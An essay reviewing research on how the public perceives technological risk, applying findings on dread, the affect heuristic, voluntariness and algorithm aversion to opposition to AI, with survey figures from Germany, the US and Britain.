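Much of the research on public perception of technological risk uses the *psychometric paradigm*, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many scales and then look for the dimensions behind the ratings. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues introduced it in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge how risky or how beneficial each of 30 activities and technologies was, and how much safer it would have to become to be acceptable. The list included nuclear power, handguns, vaccinations and bicycles. Participants also rated each item on nine scales, such as whether the risk is old or new, whether scientists understand it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread.

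The researchers averaged the answers into a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each scale, then calculated how closely each pair of columns correlated. For example, people tend to see hazards they consider new as poorly understood and slow to show their effects, so those three columns contain much the same information. Factor analysis, a statistical method, replaces each cluster of similar columns with one new scale, called a factor, and gives every hazard a score on it. Two factors captured most of the information in the nine scales.

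Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) extended the method to 81 hazards and gave the factors the names researchers still use. *Dread* covers catastrophe, fatal outcomes, gut-level fear, lack of control and involuntary exposure. The last two can sustain opposition on their own. *Unknown risk* covers novelty, delayed effects and poor scientific understanding. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both factors, microwave ovens only on unknown risk, and coal-mining accidents only on dread.

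How a hazard scores on these factors, especially dread, predicts how strictly people want the government to regulate it. The expected number of deaths predicts this less well, although experts' risk rankings follow it closely. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it twentieth. The League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year, but they thought it could kill a great many people in a disastrous year.

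These people already believed that nuclear power kills hardly anyone in a normal year, so an industry spokesperson who told them this would not have addressed their objection, which was about the worst year. Their continued opposition might then look irrational even though their concern had gone unanswered. Similarly, a low rate of everyday mistakes by an AI system doesn't address a fear of rare disasters, and a system that has been in use for only a few years can't have a long record of avoiding them.

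If people oppose an AI system because it is new and its effects are unclear, their opposition should fade as they gain good experience of it. Dread may not fade, because a catastrophe is just as terrible to imagine after decades without one. But AI as a whole has no single position on Slovic's map, since few people would give the same ratings to a program that drafts emails and a weapon that selects its own targets.

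### One feeling behind two judgements

People who think a technology is risky usually also think it has little benefit, even though dangerous technologies often survive because they are useful. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues explained this pattern in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). The *affect heuristic* is a mental shortcut in which a person judges both risk and benefit from one overall good or bad feeling about the technology.

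When the researchers gave students less time to answer, the inverse relationship between risk and benefit grew stronger, as expected if people in a hurry rely more on their feelings. In another experiment, they told students about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Students who read that nuclear power had large benefits tended to rate its risk lower, though they had learned nothing new about that risk. Efendić and colleagues repeated this experiment with larger samples in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) and again found the inverse relationship, although telling people that the benefits were low did not make them rate the risks higher.

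If the affect heuristic applies to AI, the effect of answering an objection about risk will depend on whether the answer changes how a person feels. A patient who becomes comfortable with a tool that reads X-rays may come to see it as both safer and more useful. Another patient may accept a table of error rates but feel no different, and still think the tool is pointless and somehow dangerous.

People can also have good reasons to see risk and benefit as opposites. The benefit of many uses of AI depends largely on accuracy. An AI tool that misses tumours on X-rays, for example, is both riskier and less useful than one that finds them, whereas a nuclear plant produces the same electricity whether or not it endangers its neighbours. So when people who rate AI as riskier also rate it as less beneficial, this is weaker evidence of a mental shortcut than the same pattern would be for nuclear power.

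### Sjöberg's criticism

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) and other papers that the psychometric model looks more successful than it is because researchers usually analyse averages. Averaging many people's ratings of each hazard removes most of the disagreement between people and leaves the differences between hazards, which the model explains well. When Sjöberg analysed individual ratings, the usual factors explained only about a fifth of the variance in perceived risk.

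Dread may explain why the public wants stricter rules for nuclear power than for bicycles, but that doesn't mean it explains why one neighbour accepts a power station and another doesn't. This distinction matters for persistent opposition because the people who remain opposed and the people who change their minds are judging the same technology. It is also unclear whether dread makes people perceive more risk or results from the risk they already perceive. Someone already convinced that a technology will kill thousands will naturally call it dreadful.

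### How Germans rated 71 AI scenarios

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues applied a simplified version of the psychometric method to AI. They surveyed 1,100 adults who matched the German population in age, gender, education and employment. Each participant read 15 short statements, chosen at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. Participants rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it was overall, which the researchers call its value. The researchers converted all ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

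On average, participants rated the scenarios as risky (+34.7), slightly useless (−5.2) and negative overall (−19.7). These averages depend on which scenarios the researchers included, and many were alarming, so the differences between scenarios are more informative.

| What AI does within ten years | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out medical diagnoses | +20.9 | +32.3 | +16.0 |
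| Drives cars independently | +36.1 | +22.3 | +3.6 |
| Creates valuable works of art that people trade for money | −11.2 | −37.6 | −16.0 |
| Destroys many jobs | +48.7 | −13.6 | −33.5 |
| Destroys humanity | +42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| Decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | +58.0 | −29.7 | −45.5 |

Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variance in value across the 71 scenarios (r² = 96.4%). The coefficients were β = −0.504 for risk and β = +0.710 for benefit. How likely people thought a scenario was made no significant difference. With ratings in points, and a constant worked out from the average ratings, the relationship is

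value ≈ 1.5 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit.

If two scenarios are equally useful and one is ten points riskier, its value is about five points lower. If they are equally risky and one is ten points more useful, its value is about seven points higher.

Participants sometimes welcomed AI they thought risky, but hardly ever AI they thought useless. Only 16 of the 71 scenarios had a positive average value, and participants rated 14 of those as risky and 15 as useful. The one they didn't rate as useful was humorous AI, which they considered the safest scenario of all. They viewed self-driving cars slightly positively despite rating them as riskier than average. AI that makes valuable art was one of only three scenarios they rated as safe, yet they still viewed it negatively. An artist's assurance that the software is harmless wouldn't address that view, because participants already saw little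 risk in it.

The formula gives a rough idea of what happens when someone answers an objection about risk but not a doubt about benefit. AI that decides on hiring and firing had a risk rating of +58.0 and a value of −45.5. If an employer brought the risk rating down to zero, the middle of the scale, the value would rise by 0.504 × 58.0, or about 29 points, to −16. To bring the value up to zero through safety alone, the employer would have to lower the risk rating to about −32, well below the −22.5 for humorous AI. Bringing the risk rating to zero and also raising the benefit rating from −29.7 to zero would make the value slightly positive. This calculation assumes that the formula describes cause and effect, which a survey taken at one time cannot establish.

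A person can reason this way without feeling dread or being irrational. Suppose someone accepts a technology only when its benefit, B, is greater than the expected harm, p × L, where p is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. If B is zero, no reduction in p is enough. A commuter who sees no point in an AI announcer at the station has no reason to tolerate even one wrong platform announcement a year. If a reporter asks why they oppose it, the commuter may well mention the wrong announcements, because they are a more concrete complaint than "I don't see what it's for". Fixing the announcements would not address the commuter's main reason, which is that the announcer has no benefit for them.

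A lack of benefit can therefore be a second objection that people do not state. The imagined AI in Friis and Riley's experiment offered more benefit as well as making fewer mistakes, so we cannot tell which of the two raised support for automation.

### What the 96% does and doesn't measure

The figure of 96.4% is about the averages for the scenarios, and averaging can produce a very high figure from weak individual data. The 1,100 participants gave about 16,500 sets of ratings, or 232 for each scenario. Suppose that differences between scenarios account for only 10% of the variance in individual ratings, and unrelated differences between raters account for the other 90%. For every unit of variance between scenarios there are then nine units of variance between raters. Averaging 232 independent ratings divides those nine units by 232, leaving 0.039. The differences between scenarios now account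 for

1 ÷ (1 + 0.039) ≈ 96%

of the variance in the averages. A factor that explains a tenth of what individuals say can explain nearly everything about the averages.

In this case, though, the relationship also holds fairly well between people. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) averaged each participant's ratings over the 15 scenarios and compared participants. Perceived risk and benefit explained 82% of the variance in value. People who see less benefit in AI generally have a more negative view of it, so Sjöberg's criticism is weaker here than for the studies he examined. These figures are also averages, so they describe a person's general outlook on AI better than their opinion of any one use.

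Both percentages are high partly because the questions overlap. It would be strange to call a development both useless and positive, and across the scenarios the correlation between benefit and value was 0.904. Brauner and colleagues also asked directly about risk but didn't measure what makes a risk seem dreadful or unfamiliar. Their results therefore show how closely overall judgements of AI follow perceived risk and benefit, but not how much of the perceived risk comes from dread.

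Some individual ratings are hard to take literally. Participants rated AI that makes valuable art as less useful than AI that destroys humanity (−37.6 against −29.4). They had fifteen scenarios to rate and only one question for each judgement, so many probably gave a quick general reaction. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick judgements better than careful ones.

The later paper also includes 119 academic AI experts, who rated the same scenarios as 15 points less risky and 20 points more useful than the public did. Under the public's formula, applied to individuals, the public's average value rating would rise by about 6 points (0.361 × 15.4) if people saw AI's risks as the experts do, and by about 14 points (0.703 × 20.5) if they saw its benefits as the experts do. This suggests that the public is more negative than the experts mainly because it sees fewer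 benefits. However, the experts were volunteers recruited through academic networks and publication lists, and people who see little use in AI are unlikely to work in the field.

Benefits may weigh less in countries other than Germany. In Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, 60 participants from China gave risk and benefit almost equal weight (−0.463 and +0.484), while 52 from Germany gave benefit about twice the weight of risk. Both were small convenience samples, so this is only weak evidence that the German pattern isn't universal.

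### Familiarity with AI

Experience should reduce the part of people's opposition that comes from unknown risk. In the main German sample, participants who reported more understanding of AI and more confidence in using it saw less risk in it, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.175). They also saw more benefit, and this correlation was somewhat stronger (r = +0.274). Squaring the correlations shows that familiarity accounts for about 3% of the variance in perceived risk and 8% in perceived benefit. The link with benefit could run either way, since people who expect AI to be useful have more reason to learn about it.

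Other studies conflict on whether familiarity with AI lowers or raises perceived risk. Brauner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, in which familiarity was associated with lower perceived risk from AI built for specific tasks. They also cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier. Both findings may be right, since using an AI system can remove vague fears while showing people faults they would never have thought of. That would help explain why American views of AI still lean negative even though about half of adults have used a chatbot.

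### Which risks and benefits Americans expect

An October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post asked 2,545 adults about several AI risks separately, with a margin of error of two points (Ipsos, 2026). According to ABC News, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people becoming unable to decide things for themselves without it, and 54% of greater economic inequality. The smallest share, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction.

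The poll also asked about benefits, which fewer people expected. Only 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, about the same as the share who saw a high risk of extinction. These similar shares don't show that Americans consider the two outcomes equally likely, because a "high risk" can mean a likely harm or a terrible one, while a "big chance" refers only to likelihood. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% might reasonably call that a high risk, but wouldn't call a 5% probability of easier everyday tasks a big chance.

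The difference between likelihood and severity also helps reconcile this poll with Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks earlier. It found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction in the October poll. People can be concerned about an unlikely event if it would be severe enough, as the League members were about nuclear accidents. Even so, the Quinnipiac respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

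Americans generally see some use in AI. In September 2026, CBS News found them optimistic about scientific advances from AI, and YouGov published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Their doubts vary by topic. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April poll in which 63% of voters thought AI mostly hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped. For job creation the split was 56% to 21%, and for the national economy 42% to 27%. For people's daily lives, "hurts" led "helps" by only five points.

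Someone who expects AI to cure diseases may still see no benefit in the particular system that an employer or a city proposes to install, and more news about medical breakthroughs does not address that objection. Others may believe that AI is useful but expect other people to receive the benefit, so their objection may be about fairness rather than a lack of benefit.

If dread drives the demand for regulation, people should want the most protection from AI's most catastrophic risks. The evidence for this is mixed. When Brauner and colleagues asked their German participants to choose the single most important aim of AI governance, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, while 4.7% chose robustness and security. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten US adults considered it extremely or very important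 for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the country's workers, even though job loss is a familiar harm that seldom kills anyone. With agreement around 80% on both, however, the question leaves little room to detect a difference between them.

### Hiding the name of nuclear power

*Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 1,226 Americans designed to separate dread from ordinary concern about deaths. Each participant chose a mix of energy sources to reduce the country's carbon dioxide emissions. All participants saw the *actuarial risk* of each source, the risk calculated from its record of deaths. Half also saw the names of the sources. The others saw only the figures, so they did not know which source was nuclear.

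The participants chose an electricity mix for 2050 from six sources: wind, solar, nuclear, natural gas, coal with carbon capture, and coal without it. The mix had to meet all of the country's electricity demand and halve the power sector's emissions, according to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*. Both groups also saw how many people had died in the worst accident involving each source, as Dove and Clark report in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*. This precaution meant that those who saw the name weren't the only ones thinking about disasters.

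Participants who saw the names gave nuclear power a 6.6 percentage point smaller share of the electricity mix than those who did not. Abdulla and colleagues attribute the difference to dread, and estimate that it leads people to choose 40% less nuclear generation in 2050 than they otherwise would. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because a 6.6-point drop is a 40% reduction only if nuclear's share without dread is 16.5%. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) reports that this share would be over 25%, which makes the drop only about a quarter. The 6.6-point figure is the safer measure of the names' effect because it is the direct difference between randomly assigned groups.

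However, besides provoking dread, the name can remind people of radioactive waste, nuclear weapons and expensive construction projects, none of which appear in a record of deaths. Some participants may also have doubted the official figures once they knew the figures were about nuclear power. The names of the other sources matter too. Each mix had to add up to 100%, so anyone who chose extra solar power because they liked the sound of it had to reduce another source, and nuclear could lose its share even if it frightened nobody. Identical risk figures did not lead to identical choices, so people weren't judging by those figures alone, but the experiment can't show that dread explains the entire difference.

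The nearest equivalent for AI is Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's self-driving car experiment. People were less willing to let the cars make ethical decisions when the cars were labelled as AI, but the label didn't make them judge the decisions themselves more harshly. A general dread of AI would have lowered both judgements.

Even widespread dread doesn't necessarily decide what happens to a technology. Axios pointed out that high construction costs and competition from cheap gas and renewables were holding back nuclear power in the United States more than public fear was. The researchers concluded that safer reactors would not be enough to win people over. According to Pacific Standard, some scholars think attitudes to nuclear power are too deeply rooted to change, while others expect people to become more favourable if they learn more about its benefits.

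### Messages about extinction, jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It found that warnings about human extinction were not the most effective way to mobilise people against AI, as they should have been if dread were the main source of opposition. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants the public to press for AI regulation.

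The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, which were children, existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Together, participants saw each message about 3,500 times, so large differences in the ranking are unlikely to be due to chance.

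Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well, with little difference between wordings. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and even among 18-to-24-year-olds it came fourth out of six. The advocates who ran the test were worried about extinction, so they had no obvious interest in finding that their main concern persuades so few people, although they began with a theory that it wouldn't be persuasive.

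Three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say on a theme. One unsuccessful message, in which AI was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, considerably lowered the average for mental health. The method also measures only the messages' relative strength, so some theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive. Nobody in the test signed a petition or contacted a representative. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

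Trippenbach and colleagues offer several psychological reasons for the poor result on extinction, including that people tend to avoid thinking about death and have difficulty engaging with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. A simpler possibility is that many participants thought extinction unlikely and saw no reason to act on it.

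The test is a problem for any theory that the size of the possible catastrophe sustains opposition to AI, but less of one for the idea that gut-level fear does. In Slovic's work, the hazards that could kill the most people were generally also the ones people found most frightening. With AI, the most frightening harms may not be the deadliest. Focus-group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide and whose cases became prominent in news coverage of chatbots. A parent can dread one such death more than human extinction, which is hard to picture.

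Public attention has also changed since October 2025. A year later, Ortutay and Sanders wrote that AI escaping human control was becoming a more pressing concern, and that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced systems were calling for a slowdown. Extinction might therefore do better in a new test. The October 2026 poll only weakly supports this, since twice as many Americans saw a high risk of widespread job losses as saw a high risk of extinction.

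## Risks people did not choose and cannot control

Many people accept a large risk they choose themselves, such as mountaineering, but object to a much smaller one that someone else chooses for them. If some opposition to AI works this way, making AI more accurate will not end it, because the complaint is about who decides. Researchers have tried since the 1960s to measure how much difference choice makes, but their early figures are much less reliable than their reputation suggests.

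### Starr's thousandfold difference

The American engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known attempt to determine which risks people will accept in his 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He reasoned that society uses trial and error to find an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes, so it should be possible to infer the accepted risks from accident records. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”*, he calculated the deaths per person per hour of exposure and the average annual benefit per person for each activity. He then plotted risk against benefit, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities.

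Starr compared the curves for voluntary and involuntary risks and suggested that people will accept voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. He also suggested that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed the natural hazards point arbitrarily because he had no benefit figure for it. Without that point, the acceptable involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, while the acceptable voluntary risk rose with the power of 1.8. Because the curves rise at such different rates, they cross, so the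 ratio between the two risks changes with the benefit and the risks are equal where the curves meet.

The individual points were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that a method based on the utility industry's output gives at most $100. Under Starr's third-power rule, a benefit ten times smaller makes the acceptable risk 1,000 times smaller. Electricity still kills the same number of people, so this reasonable change to one estimate would move it from the involuntary curve to the voluntary one, removing the whole thousandfold difference in its case.

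Accident records also show what people put up with, which may differ from what they find acceptable. Otway and Cohen pointed out that people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog post about research by Slovic and his colleagues, explains that people may demand stricter standards for involuntary hazards because those hazards are often catastrophic as well. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter a good deal, so Starr's critics undermined his number more than the general idea.

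### Choosing, controlling and leaving

Motor vehicles are an odd fit on a curve for involuntary risks, because drivers decide when to set out and how fast to go. But many drivers could not keep their jobs without a car. "Voluntary" can mean that a person chose to be exposed, that they can influence what happens, or that they can stop, and often only some of these are true.

| Situation | Did the person choose it? | Can they affect the outcome? | Can they leave? |
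|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to work where there is no bus | Partly | Yes | Only by changing jobs or moving |
| Flying on holiday | Yes | No | Not before landing |
| Asking a chatbot for a recipe | Yes | Yes, by changing or ignoring the answer | Yes |
| Seeing AI summaries above search results | No | Yes, by scrolling past | Yes, by finding another search engine |
| Meeting an employer's quota for using AI | No | Yes, by deciding what to ask | Only by accepting a penalty or resigning |
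| Having an insurer's AI assess a claim | No | No | Only by changing insurer, usually too late |

A company that addresses one objection to AI may leave others unresolved. For example, an insurer could let customers choose at the start whether AI will assess their claims, but give them no way to challenge a result or change their minds.

Slovic counted lack of control and involuntary exposure as part of dread, but *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) suggests that they sometimes form a separate dimension. Americans rated COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each disease on nine of the usual scales. For all four hazards, ratings of catastrophe, fatal consequences and feelings of dread went together. For two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor, separate from both dread and unknown risk. The researchers analysed each hazard separately, so the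 factors describe differences between people, which Slovic's studies hid by averaging people's ratings.

Someone could therefore feel little dread about those two hazards and still resent having no choice. If AI is similar, reassurance about disasters won't satisfy that person. But disease outbreaks and vaccines are very different from chatbots, and results from two of four hazards are limited evidence for a new dimension. People who felt they had no control also tended to feel they had no choice, so it may be hard to tell the two complaints apart in surveys, even where the remedies differ.

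### AI that people did not ask for

Many people now encounter AI without looking for it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, while 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot. In a British survey of 2,055 adults in June 2026, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026).

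Most Americans also feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found that 57% felt this way, while 13% thought they had a lot of control. The share who wanted more control rose from 55% to 61% in a year, and only 17% were comfortable with what they had. Yet 73% were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks. Since 61% and 73% add up to 134%, at least 34% of adults must both want more control and be willing to use AI. They could want better terms of use without wanting to be rid of the technology.

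People can easily tell a pollster that they want more control, so it helps to ask what they would give up for it. EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* describes a survey in which 31% of American adults said they would drop a product altogether if they couldn't turn off its AI assistant. They were only stating an intention, and fewer would probably follow through if the product were their phone. PPC Land's *81% of consumers fear AI data access but daily use keeps climbing* reports a browser maker's survey in which 26% of people had difficulty managing AI features or turning them off.

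Unwanted AI in search results is one of the easier complaints to address. TweakTown's *AI should be a choice. Here's where you stand* explains that the search engine DuckDuckGo offers one version with AI features and another without them. In a poll of its users, 90% voted against AI, though people who choose DuckDuckGo are unusually sceptical and only those who cared had a reason to vote. Someone who objected to getting AI by default can now search without it. If they still oppose AI in search, the default wasn't their only reason.

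### AI that employers require

Employers can make AI much harder to refuse. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target received a warning the first time, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

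Another 31.2% of staff used the assistant for the first time in April and 9.1% in May, though nearly half had apparently still not tried it. The researchers could also read the queries, which made the policy look less successful than these figures alone would suggest to a manager. Among those who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity surged toward the end of the month, and 31% of queries were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

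The company later halved the target, and its branches introduced the change at different times, so the researchers could compare staff under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per person per month, or 30%. About 90% of the lost queries were repeats or off-task, and the number of genuine work queries hardly changed. Sales staff, the only group for whom the researchers had individual results, sold 7% more per month.

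Staff therefore did much of the extra querying under the higher target to satisfy their employer. The study is better evidence that compulsory use is a poor measure of approval than that staff objected to AI, because people who like a tool also pad their figures when they have only 50 real questions a month to ask it. Even staff who had used the assistant before it was compulsory sent fewer pointless queries once the target fell.

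Some employees use AI even though they say they object to it. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees. In organisations that provide AI tools, 43% of employees who never used them said they were ethically opposed to using AI, as did 25% of those who used them infrequently. It would therefore be a mistake to count every AI user as a supporter.

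### AI that institutions use on people

Patients and job applicants may have no chance to refuse AI because they never learn that an institution is using it. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, found that 46% of American adults weren't sure whether a healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care, and 53% thought they had little or no say in its use. While 21% were comfortable with how much say they had, 63% wanted more.

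The same survey suggests that people care more about being told about some uses of AI than others. About 81% wanted their provider to tell them if AI analysed their scans, compared with 56% if it scheduled their appointments. Notice alone would not let patients refuse AI, and many want that option too. For each of four possible uses in Britain's National Health Service, between 58% and 63% of the public wanted both advance notice and the option to refuse, according to King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*.

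Workers managed by AI often find it restrictive and look for ways around it, according to research reviewed in *From Tool to Agent* (2026). Some warehouse workers, for example, play "work games" that defeat the system's measurements while appearing to comply. Like the staff who repeated their queries, they cannot avoid the system without quitting, so they take back some control over the outcome.

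However, many people accept some uses of AI even when those affected can't refuse. Kennedy and colleagues found that 70% of Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits, and 61% said the same about identifying criminal suspects. Most respondents probably expected AI to examine other people, and they could see that a fraud check would be useless if fraudsters could decline it. A lack of choice seems to matter most to people who expect AI to be used on them and see no good reason why they shouldn't be able to refuse.

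### Why use and concern can rise together

Concern about AI has persisted as more people use it, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main reason people dislike it. In the United States, chatbot use spread between 2024 and 2026, but the share of people more concerned than excited about AI barely moved, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. In Britain, the share who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. Generation Z, the youngest adults in the British survey, are more likely than older groups to use AI regularly, to think its risks outweigh its benefits and to limit their use of it.

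Pressure from employers and default settings can explain part of this, but probably not most of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of American adults use chatbots to look for information and 25% use them for fun, which employers rarely require. Three in ten adults also said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% said chatbots hurt it.

Competition can also lead people to use a technology they would rather nobody had. Suppose two people apply for the same job, and AI can write a more polished application than either of them. If only one uses it, that person has an advantage. If both do, their chances are equal again, but the employer learns less about each of them. Both applicants have a reason to use AI whatever the other does, yet both might vote to ban it from job applications. These choices are consistent, because each applicant controls their own application but not the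 rules of the competition. This may partly explain why Americans in the October ABC poll judged AI more favourably for themselves than for society.

Whether using AI under pressure counts as consent depends on the person's alternatives. Consent to a risk ordinarily requires knowing about it and being able to refuse with bearable consequences. A patient who doesn't know that AI read their scan meets neither condition. The medical-device company's staff knew about the assistant. Many people could bear a fine of 2% of a month's pay, but a warning on an employee's record may do much more harm in the long run. The job applicants consent to using AI, given that their rivals can use it. None of this is consent to the policy that put them in that position, so a company can't cite high usage as proof that the public has accepted its technology.

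### Accepting an algorithm that users can adjust

People can be much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they have some control over the outcome. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks in a mathematics test. Participants earned more for accurate predictions and could rely on either their own judgement or a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

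In a second experiment, the researchers asked 816 people to do the same task and varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

A limit of 2 percentiles on adjustments was almost as effective as a limit of 10. Even if participants had adjusted every prediction by 2 percentiles in the right direction, the average error could have fallen only from 17.5 to 15.5. The hope of correcting the model's mistakes therefore doesn't explain so large a change well, and the researchers concluded that people wanted some control but didn't need much. They also found that people preferred another participant's predictions when they could adjust them, so people's wish for control isn't limited to predictions made by machines.

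A replication supports the main result but couldn't test the most surprising part, that a token adjustment is enough. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict hourly demand for rental bikes with the help of a model that was wrong by about 80 bikes on average. Significantly more people chose the model when they could adjust its predictions, but they could adjust them by up to 50 bikes, more than half of the average error. In the original study, the limit was 2 percentiles, about a ninth of the average error of 17.5. Showing participants how the model worked had no significant effect on whether they chose it, which suggests that an explanation is a poor substitute for control. Another replication, also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed that adjustment helps and reported problems reproducing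 the earlier results.

All of these experiments used models that predict a number. Chatbot users can already rewrite or ignore the output, and many are still wary of AI, so offering them control may not help much. The results also suggest that a company could win over many users by adding a slider that changes almost nothing. That would increase use without addressing their objection, because they would still have no real control.

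The participants were also using the model for their own gain. When an AI system assesses benefit claims, claimants can't be allowed to adjust their scores, since everyone would raise their own. Letting a clerk overrule the system gives the clerk control but may not give the claimant any. To have control over the outcome, a claimant needs something like an appeal to a person who can change the decision.

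### The same tool, offered and then imposed

Suppose a clinic with 1,000 patients introduces an AI telephone assistant that sends callers to a doctor, a nurse or a pharmacist. The assistant and the human receptionist each send 5% of their callers to the wrong one. At first, patients can choose between them. If each patient calls once and 600 choose the assistant, it makes 30 mistakes and the receptionist makes 20. The clinic then removes the receptionist, and the assistant makes all 50 mistakes.

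The total is the same, and so is each patient's risk, but 400 people now have to use an assistant they had turned down. The other 600 can no longer go back to the receptionist if the assistant starts to annoy them. Halving the error rate would not restore either group's choice, but bringing back the receptionist would. A patient who opposed the assistant only after it became compulsory would be objecting to the terms on which the clinic provided it.

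Real patients probably wouldn't choose at random, though. Suppose the assistant has trouble with strong accents, so it gets 3% of calls wrong for the 600 patients who chose it and would get 8% wrong for the 400 who avoided it. It would then make 18 mistakes in the first group and 32 in the second, which is still 5% across all 1,000 patients. When patients had a choice, the assistant made 18 mistakes and the receptionist made 20, for a total of 38. Taking the choice away causes 12 more mistakes, all among the people who had avoided the assistant.

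An opt-out lets people act on what they know about themselves, which an average error rate leaves out. An experiment that compares an optional tool with a compulsory one therefore has to hold each participant's own risk fixed, not just the average, because people who oppose the compulsory version may have worked out that they are in the 8% group.

### Risks that nobody can decline alone

Some of the harms people fear from AI don't depend on whether they use it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of Americans expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure. A bank, employer or doctor may enter a person's records into a chatbot even if that person never uses one. A translator who refuses to use AI can still lose work to it, and if an AI system caused a catastrophe, it would also harm people who don't use AI.

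A person's total risk from AI comes from their own use and everyone else's. Opting out eliminates only the risk from their own use. That may solve nearly the whole problem for someone who worries about bad advice from a chatbot, but it does almost nothing for someone who worries about mass unemployment, which would result mostly from other people's use.

Opt-outs can also disappear as other people stop using them. The clinic may keep a receptionist for 400 patients, but probably not for 10. Each patient who switches to the assistant makes the receptionist more expensive per remaining patient, until the clinic cuts the position. The last ten patients then lose their choice because of decisions other people made freely. To protect them, somebody would have to require the clinic to keep the receptionist and decide who pays.

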